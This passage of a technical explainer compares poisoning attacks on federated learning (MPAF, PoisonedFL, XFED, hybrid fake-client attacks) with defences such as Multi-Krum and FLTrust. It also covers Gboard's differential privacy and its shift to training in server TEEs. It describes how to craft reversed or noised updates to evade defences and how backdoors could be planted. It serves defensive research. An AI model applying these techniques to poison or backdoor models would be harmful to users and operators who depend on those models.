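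Another defence looks for clients whose updates are unusually similar, since all the fake clients send the same one. Adding different random noise to each fake update defeated this defence, though the noise had to be slightly larger than the update. Even with the noise, the attack left the model close to random guessing. A third defence shrinks the model's total change to a fixed length at the end of training. This reduced the model's error, but the error remained high because shrinking the change doesn't alter its direction.

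Secure aggregation would rule out the first two defences. The first also requires recognising the same client in different rounds, which is difficult when phones take part anonymously and perhaps only once.

### The value of a little real data

Attacks that imitate honest updates usually need real data. Mozaffari and colleagues compared three kinds of attacker: one with only fake clients, one with only compromised devices, and a hybrid with a few compromised devices and many fake clients. The hybrid attacker trains an image generator on photos stolen from the compromised devices and gives the generated images to the fake clients.

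The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attacker removed on CIFAR-10 when it controlled 10% of all clients. The costs assume, as earlier, that each hacked device costs $1 and that one device in a hundred has the target application.

| Defence | 112 fake ($112) | 1 compromised, 110 fake ($111) | 5 compromised, 106 fake ($500) | 100 compromised ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 27.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.0 |
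| Trimmed mean | 39.8 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.3 | 35.2 | 47.8 | 49.3 |
| Clipping at 0.5 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| Clipping at 2.0 | 58.0 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 |

Using data from five compromised devices did almost as much damage as controlling a hundred devices. The generator was important: when fake clients reused the photos from five compromised devices directly, their updates were too similar, and the loss under Multi-Krum was only 6.5 points. An attacker with suitable public data could use it instead of stolen photos and wouldn't need to compromise any devices.

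The comparison probably exaggerates the value of real data, because the attacker with only fake clients used MPAF, while the others used a stronger attack tailored to each defence. Against Multi-Krum, even 251 fake clients using MPAF lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. In Xie and colleagues' test against the same defence on the same dataset, PoisonedFL, which also uses no real data, lowered accuracy by 55 points with a somewhat smaller share of fake clients.

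The attacks were also much weaker on FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting. With 10% of clients malicious, fake clients lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 4.9 points, and compromised clients lowered it by 4.9 to 8.8. These figures are based on the highest accuracy reached in any round, so the damage to the final model may have been greater.

An attacker can also use global models to make a substitute for real data. Xie and colleagues created artificial training images from the first 40 global models, and a classifier trained on those images misclassified only 9.9% of real digits. Older attacks using the artificial images were mostly weaker than the same attacks using every honest client's update, and far weaker than PoisonedFL.

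### Compromised phones that work alone

*XFED*, published in April 2026, returns to attacks from compromised devices because identity checks may expose fake clients. Its attacker spreads malware that makes each infected phone poison the model without contacting the others. This avoids the network traffic and central control that might reveal a coordinated attack.

Each phone trains honestly on its owner's data, then subtracts a vector that points in the same direction as its own update. In the stronger version of the attack, this changes the update's length from a to a − μ, with a negative value meaning that the update is reversed. If a = 1 and μ = 1.8, the phone sends its honest update reversed and shortened to length 0.8. The phone sets μ based on the typical size of recent changes in the global model, so that the result is unlikely to stand out.

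One test trained a model to classify the shopping records over 500 rounds, with 10,000 clients, of which 20% were malicious and 1% were selected per round. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost. The last column gives PoisonedFL's results on the same data, taken from Xie and colleagues' own experiments.

| Defence | XFED | MPAF | PoisonedFL | PoisonedFL, tested by Xie and colleagues |
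|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 70.7 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 90.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 61.0 | 59.2 | 62.2 | 45.5 |
| Median | 44.7 | 22.8 | 43.2 | 53.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 40.2 | 45.2 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| FLTrust | 2.9 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 45.8 |
| FLAME | 71.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 15.8 |

The results for FLTrust conflict. *XFED* recommends it as the most reliable defence, while Xie and colleagues found that PoisonedFL defeated it. Training time may explain part of the difference, since PoisonedFL's effect builds up over the rounds and most of Xie and colleagues' runs lasted at least 6,000 rounds. *XFED* also describes PoisonedFL as highly sensitive to its settings. FLTrust also needs trusted data that represent all the clients. In a smaller test, accuracy without any attack fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when 70% of the trusted data came from a single class.

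The test also gives each infected phone more information than it would have in practice. XFED estimates μ from changes between consecutive global models, and the paper assumes that the attacker receives the model in every round. With 1% selection, a phone receives about 5 of the 500 models and has about a 5% chance of ever receiving two in a row. Infected phones could share their models, but then they would no longer be working alone. A phone working alone could also estimate μ from models many rounds apart, but less accurately.

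### Whether an attacker could reach 20%

All these papers assume a share of malicious clients and then measure the damage. None reports enrolling a fake client in a real service or infecting phones to alter their training. The 20% used in the main tests of PoisonedFL and XFED is therefore an assumption, not an estimate of the share an attacker could achieve.

Cao and Gong argue that fake clients are cheap because free software can emulate several Android phones on one computer. Xie and colleagues give Google's next-word prediction as an example of a system that an attacker could join this way from a laptop. Mozaffari and colleagues rule out large numbers of fake clients in Gboard and Siri, but consider the attack more plausible for a model trained on user data from a social network that already has many fake accounts.

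Simulating a phone with an emulator is cheap, but a server might not accept the simulated phone. To join Google's system, an attacker would have to defeat attestation or obtain real phones. The table shows how this requirement affects the cost of adding 20% fake clients to two of the Gboard populations listed earlier. The lower price is what Mozaffari and colleagues assumed for a hacked device, and the higher one is what Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed for each phone.

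| Population | Fake clients needed | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 million (Portuguese in Portugal) | 166,000 | $166,000 | $4.2 million |
| 13 million (US English) | 2.6 million | $2.6 million | $65 million |

Emulated phones could cost far less than $1 each if the server accepted them. An attacker might also need fewer clients than the table shows, because fake clients can always be ready to train. For US English, this could reduce the 2.6 million by up to a factor of five, to about 520,000, which is still a very large number of devices to get past attestation.

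XFED avoids the problem of fake clients, but the attacker must still control many devices. The paper notes that 20% of a system with a million participants is 200,000 devices. Its examples of malware, such as the Android trojans Triada and Joker, show that criminals can infect phones, but not that they could infect the phones of a fifth of one app's users unnoticed.

Checking participants' identities would make fake clients harder to enrol, but phones could no longer take part anonymously. Such checks suit hospitals better. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes a registry of approved participants, so that the server discards updates from anyone else. However, the paper assumes that an attacker with unapproved identities can still obtain the current global model.

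## Gboard's defences, from added noise to training on the server

Google has changed how it protects Gboard's users from other participants. From 2022, phones still received the intermediate models, but the server added enough noise to give a formal limit on what those models revealed about any one phone. In the system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, phones upload encrypted data and Google's servers train the model, so phones no longer need the intermediate models.

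### Noise that partly cancels out

Standard differentially private training relies on random selection. If the server picks each phone with a probability of one in a thousand, an observer can't tell whether a particular phone took part in a given round, and about a thousandth of the noise gives the same guarantee for that round. Google can't rely on random selection, because phones become available when their owners charge them.

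Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) proposed DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), a method that works without random selection, in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*. Its privacy guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the order in which clients take part. The method uses the fact that each global model is the starting model plus the sum of all updates so far, so accuracy depends on the noise in that running total, not on the noise in each round.

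If training lasts eight rounds, the server groups them into blocks of one, two (1–2, 3–4 and so on), four and eight rounds. It adds noise once to the sum of the updates in each block. To calculate the model after round 7, it adds the noisy sums for rounds 1–4, 5–6 and 7, which contain three pieces of noise instead of seven.

The drawback is that each update now appears in several blocks. If Maria takes part in round 3, her update enters the blocks 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8, so each block needs twice as much noise (√4) to hide it. The tradeoff is worthwhile over thousands of rounds, but not over eight. Over 2,048 rounds, each update enters 12 blocks, and no model uses more than 11 blocks. If each phone takes part once, the noise in any model is at most √12 × √11, or about 11.5 times what would hide one update in a single sum. Independent noise in each round would build up to √2,048, or about 45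 times that amount.

Consecutive models share many of the same blocks, so their noise is correlated. Later versions choose the correlation by numerical optimisation, so that the server subtracts part of each round's noise in later rounds. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, tested one such version on Gboard's Indonesian model. Its ε was 3.93, compared with 9.29 for the block method, with about the same accuracy.

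### Why the guarantee covers every intermediate model

The privacy calculation treats the whole series of noisy sums as public. The server computes every global model from these sums, and further calculation on them can't reveal more about the underlying data than the sums themselves do. An attacker who subtracts consecutive models, or combines them to undo the correlation in the noise, learns no more than the guarantee allows. Xu and colleagues state that the guarantee covers the intermediate models sent to phones.

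A malicious participant who steers the model doesn't weaken this protection either. Xu and colleagues note that a misbehaving client does not weaken the guarantee for well-behaved clients.

Clipping limits how much any one phone can change the model, but the published algorithms leave it to the phones, including any malicious ones. The server couldn't check the clipping for the US English and Spanish models that Google trained with secure aggregation. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes an attestation token that phones sent, which the server used to keep out botnets and then discarded.

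The guarantee is no stronger against an attacker who sees only the finished model, although the canary tests described earlier suggest that such an attacker learns far less.

### How a six-day wait enters the calculation

Google measures the privacy loss of these models mainly with a quantity called ρ, which it then converts to ε. For Gaussian noise,

ρ = ½ · (largest shift one phone can cause / standard deviation of the noise)²

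The shift covers everything the phone contributes during training, so it depends on how often the phone takes part. Two numbers describe this. The minimum separation is the smallest number of rounds between two contributions from the same phone, and the maximum participations is the largest number of rounds any phone can join.

Phones enforce the wait between participations with a timer, so Google has to convert hours into rounds. Daly and colleagues describe an English model that trained in the old system for 8,616 rounds over 85 days, with a wait of 144 hours. At about 101 rounds a day, that six-day wait should correspond to about 608 rounds. But the speed of training varied, and by round 5,000 a phone could have participated at most eight times, at least 561 rounds apart. Google calculated both limits from when each round finished.

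The calculation then assumes the worst case, in which a phone took part as early and as often as the limits allowed, and all its updates had the maximum length and pointed in the same direction. The value of ρ grows roughly in proportion to the number of participations, or somewhat faster, because the effects of separate contributions overlap.

When a language has few users, the minimum separation between a phone's contributions can't be long. With 0.83 million phones in Portugal and 6,500 per round, the server would run out of new phones after about 127 rounds. Xu and colleagues describe a Portuguese next-word model with a minimum separation of only 54 rounds, so a phone could contribute eight times in 530 rounds. In Brazil, which has about 16.6 million phones, McMahan and colleagues trained a model for 2,000 rounds without using any phone twice.

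Larger cohorts shorten the separation but can still improve privacy. If the server doubles both the cohort and the noise, the ratio of noise to the combined update stays the same, so accuracy should stay the same, but each person's update is half as large relative to the noise. In Brazil, raising the cohort from 6,500 to 12,000 reduced the minimum separation to 1,181 rounds and allowed a second participation, yet ε fell from 1.25 to 0.98.

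### What the published budgets promise one user

In February 2024, Xu and Zhang reported in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* that more than 30 Gboard models had differential privacy guarantees with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. They describe an ε of around 10 as reasonable and around 1 as strong. According to McMahan and colleagues, Google had replaced all of Gboard's federated language models with differentially private ones by May 2025.

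Many of these ε values guarantee little on their own. With an ε of 4.84, the evidence can multiply an attacker's odds by up to 126, which could turn a 10% suspicion about Maria's phone into 93%. But because δ is so small, an increase this large would occur only in extremely unlikely outcomes. Since the noise is Gaussian, ρ gives a more informative limit. Even if an attacker sees every model and knows everyone else's updates and exactly what Maria's phone would send, her participation shifts the attacker's best test by at most √(2ρ) standard deviations.

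The last column below shows how often such an attacker could detect her at a false positive rate of 1%. The values of ρ and ε for the Portuguese next-word model come from Xu and colleagues, and the others from McMahan and colleagues.

| Model | ρ | ε | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 0.022 | 1.23 | 1.7% |
| Spanish (Spain) | 0.202 | 4.00 | 4.5% |
| English | 0.29 | 4.84 | 5.9% |
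| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.749 | 8.19 | 14% |
| Spanish (Mexico) | 1.39 | 11.58 | 25% |
| Portuguese (Portugal), next word | 1.86 | 13.69 | 35% |

Even for the weakest of these models, an ideal attacker would fail to detect Maria about two-thirds of the time. A real attacker, who doesn't know everyone else's updates, would do worse. Collecting Gboard's intermediate models after 2022 was therefore a poor way to learn about an individual, although the noise doesn't hide traits that many users share.

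Each privacy budget covers a single training run, so if Maria's phone helps train two models, their values of ρ add up. The guarantee applies to one device, so someone who types on two phones could cause twice the shift. It also doesn't cover any privacy lost when engineers tune settings or choose which version to release.

### How training on the server works

The new system builds on a design that Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, published two years earlier. Google had already used this approach in Gboard to find new words in more than 900 languages, as InfoQ's *confidential federated analytics* (2025) reported. Training a model works as follows:

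1. A phone selects the data that a training task needs. It downloads a public encryption key and an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data.
2. The phone checks that both the policy and the software managing the keys appear in a public log. It then encrypts the data, ties it to the policy and uploads it. Its part in the training is over.
3. On the server, a training program starts inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and asks a key management service for the decryption key.
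4. The key management service, which also runs in TEEs, checks the program against the policy and releases the key only if they match.
5. The program trains the model on the decrypted data, clips each user's update and adds noise. It can pass some of the work to other TEEs after checking what software they run.
6. The program releases finished results, such as a noisy version of the model, to Google's engineers.

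The access policy contains the full text of the Python training program and digital fingerprints of the software that runs it, down to the firmware. If even one line of the program were changed, the service would not release the key. The program can also enforce a privacy budget. In Daly and colleagues' example, it stops with an error if ρ would exceed 0.58.

Phones accept only policies that are in the log, so outsiders can find out what Google may do with the data by reading the log instead of examining phones. An independent non-profit organisation runs the log that Eichner and colleagues describe. Google can keep some details private, such as a model's design, by loading them while the program runs, but auditors can still check that these parts don't bypass the noise.

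The service also has to stop anyone from releasing the same result twice with different noise, because averaging the two would remove some of it. If a program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206, it may restart from its saved state after any of rounds 200 to 205. It may not restart from an earlier state, because it would then release the model from round 200 again. The service keeps a record of the latest release, and the program cannot release anything without updating that record.

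Finally, the keys expire. If they last 30 days and Google spends six collecting uploads, the program has 24 days to finish.

### The two systems compared

| | Training on phones | Training on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Phones that contributed to a Japanese model | 8.5 million over 38 days | 17.8 million, collected in about six days |
| Minimum separation, English model at 5,000 rounds | 561 rounds | 1,822 rounds |
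| Maximum participations, same model | 8 | 3 |
| Noise needed for ρ = 0.232, same model | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| ρ of the English models in a live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Time to train the models in the live test | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The server has all the uploads before training starts, so it can spread each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. It no longer has to use whichever phones are charging at the time. Preparing an upload also takes much less work than training, so phones rarely fail to finish.

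In the live test, each version of the model went to 3.5 million devices. Daly and colleagues found that the best new model performed about as well as the one in production on typing speed and how often users corrected words. For the ideal attacker in the previous table, the change in ρ lowers the highest possible detection rate from about 12% to 5%. Daly and colleagues also say that server-trained models can be more accurate, but the live test showed about the same quality with better privacy. They publish no accuracy figures for the two systems. They tried only one configuration per model, so further tuning might improve the results.

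The improvement in ρ comes from the better schedule, not from hiding the intermediate models. The calculation still treats every model in the series as public, as it did when phones received them, so the published budgets don't count the additional protection of keeping the models from participants. Eichner and colleagues expected that a system releasing only the final model could offer a much stronger guarantee, but the proofs available for neural networks are too limited to support that yet.

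### What a malicious phone loses

A phone no longer needs a model to contribute, because all the training happens after it uploads its data. Daly and colleagues do not say outright that no intermediate model ever reaches a phone, and their live test sent phones some versions of a server-trained model before Google had chosen one for general release. An attacker in the test group might have extracted one. But the test sent only a few selected versions, not a new model every few minutes, and an attacker needs two consecutive models to isolate the contribution of a single cohort.

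The attacker also loses control over the update, because the server's program computes it from the uploaded data and clips it. A phone can't enlarge its update to replace the global model or reverse it to damage training. All the data is on the server before the first round, so the attacker can't adapt it to later models. Attacks such as PoisonedFL and Neurotoxin, which need recent global models to craft each update, no longer work as designed. An attacker also can't raise the loss on Maria's records and check whether it falls in the next model.

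An attacker no longer gains an advantage during training by staying available all day, because the program uses every upload about equally often. Training the Japanese model required 19.5 million contributions, and there were 17.8 million uploads, so the program used each upload about 1.1 times. An attacker who sent 0.01% of the uploads, or 1,780, would supply about 0.01% of the training data.

### What a malicious phone can still do

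Someone who controls a phone's software could still upload any text, including text that nobody would ever type, because the checks let the phone verify what the server is running but don't verify anything about the phone. Clipping limits how much each upload can change the model, and the earlier experiments suggest that a small share of bad data does little harm to overall accuracy.

Backdoors are harder to rule out, because an attacker could still supply the mislabelled examples required for Wang and colleagues' rare-input attack. In their tests, 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious, which for the Japanese model would have meant 89,000 to 178,000 malicious uploads.

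Encryption also makes false data harder to investigate, because Google's engineers can't read the uploads. Any filter has to be part of the training program, which is public, so an attacker could read its rules before preparing the data. An attacker might also try to upload many times from one phone. In the design by Eichner and colleagues, the phone keeps the record of its past contributions, and a modified phone could ignore that record. Google may well have other checks against this, such as the attestation it used in the old system.

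The finished model also still runs on users' phones, so anyone who can extract it can study or copy it as before.

### The price of moving the data

In the old system, the text people typed stayed on their phones. Now an encrypted copy goes to Google, and its secrecy depends on the TEEs. If the TEEs failed, an attacker could obtain the training text itself. A break-in at the old server would have exposed updates, and the attacker would have had to reconstruct the text from them. Secure aggregation would have hidden even the separate updates.

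Eichner and colleagues argue that users are safe as long as either the hardware works as promised or nobody running the system exploits its flaws. The hardware does have known weaknesses. They exclude three kinds of attack from what their design is meant to withstand:

- physical attacks on the machine, for instance by monitoring the connections between its chips;
- side channels, which reveal information through things like timing or the pattern of memory use;
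- flaws in the processor or in the software running inside the TEE.

The AMD processors in this design do not stop the host computer from tracking which parts of memory a program uses, or from seeing whether the encrypted contents of a memory location have changed. Such leaks could expose the encryption keys or the random noise, which an attacker could then subtract from the released models. The design had no specific protection against these leaks when its description was last revised in March 2025.

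The expiry dates also don't guarantee deletion, because a TEE has no trusted clock of its own. A dishonest operator could report an old time and keep the keys usable for longer than promised.

These risks concern people with access to Google's servers. A malicious participant has no such access, so the new system clearly protects users better against one another. But it makes them rely more on Google and on the makers of its processors. Google is trying to reduce that reliance when it collects statistics. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a design that combines TEEs with cryptographic aggregation, so that users depend less on any single safeguard. Training a model is more complicated than adding up counts, and Eichner and colleagues list the combination as future work for their own system.

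### Other ways to keep the model from participants

Using TEEs on the server does not by itself hide the model. Meta's Papaya system, as Daly and colleagues describe it, uses them to combine updates, but phones still need the current model to compute those updates. Papaya sends the newest model to each phone that connects and includes the phone's update whenever it arrives, instead of organising phones into rounds. An attacker could therefore collect a new version whenever one of its phones connected, and could still send a crafted update. Google's discontinued service for outside developers had the same weakness.

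Putting the TEE on the client, as Intel's OpenFL does, would hide the model and keep raw data on the device. The server could also check what code each client ran before accepting an update. But suitable TEEs are still not widely available on phones, and a phone's owner has physical access to the hardware. Putting the TEE on the server instead removes that access.

The encrypted training that Yıldırım and colleagues propose requires no trust in hardware, but it suits institutions better than phones, which drop out too often.

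| Approach | Participants see intermediate models | Participants can craft updates | Raw data leaves the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on phones, TEEs on the server | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training in a TEE on each client | Only if the TEE fails | Only if the TEE fails | No |
| Training an encrypted model on each client | Only noisy copies | Yes | No |
| Training in TEEs on the server | Only versions sent out for testing | No | Yes, encrypted |

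For phones, training on the server is the most practical of the three approaches that hide the model. It also removes the limit phones place on model size, although Daly and colleagues had so far trained only models of up to 10 million parameters. Much larger models would probably need TEEs that can use graphics processors.
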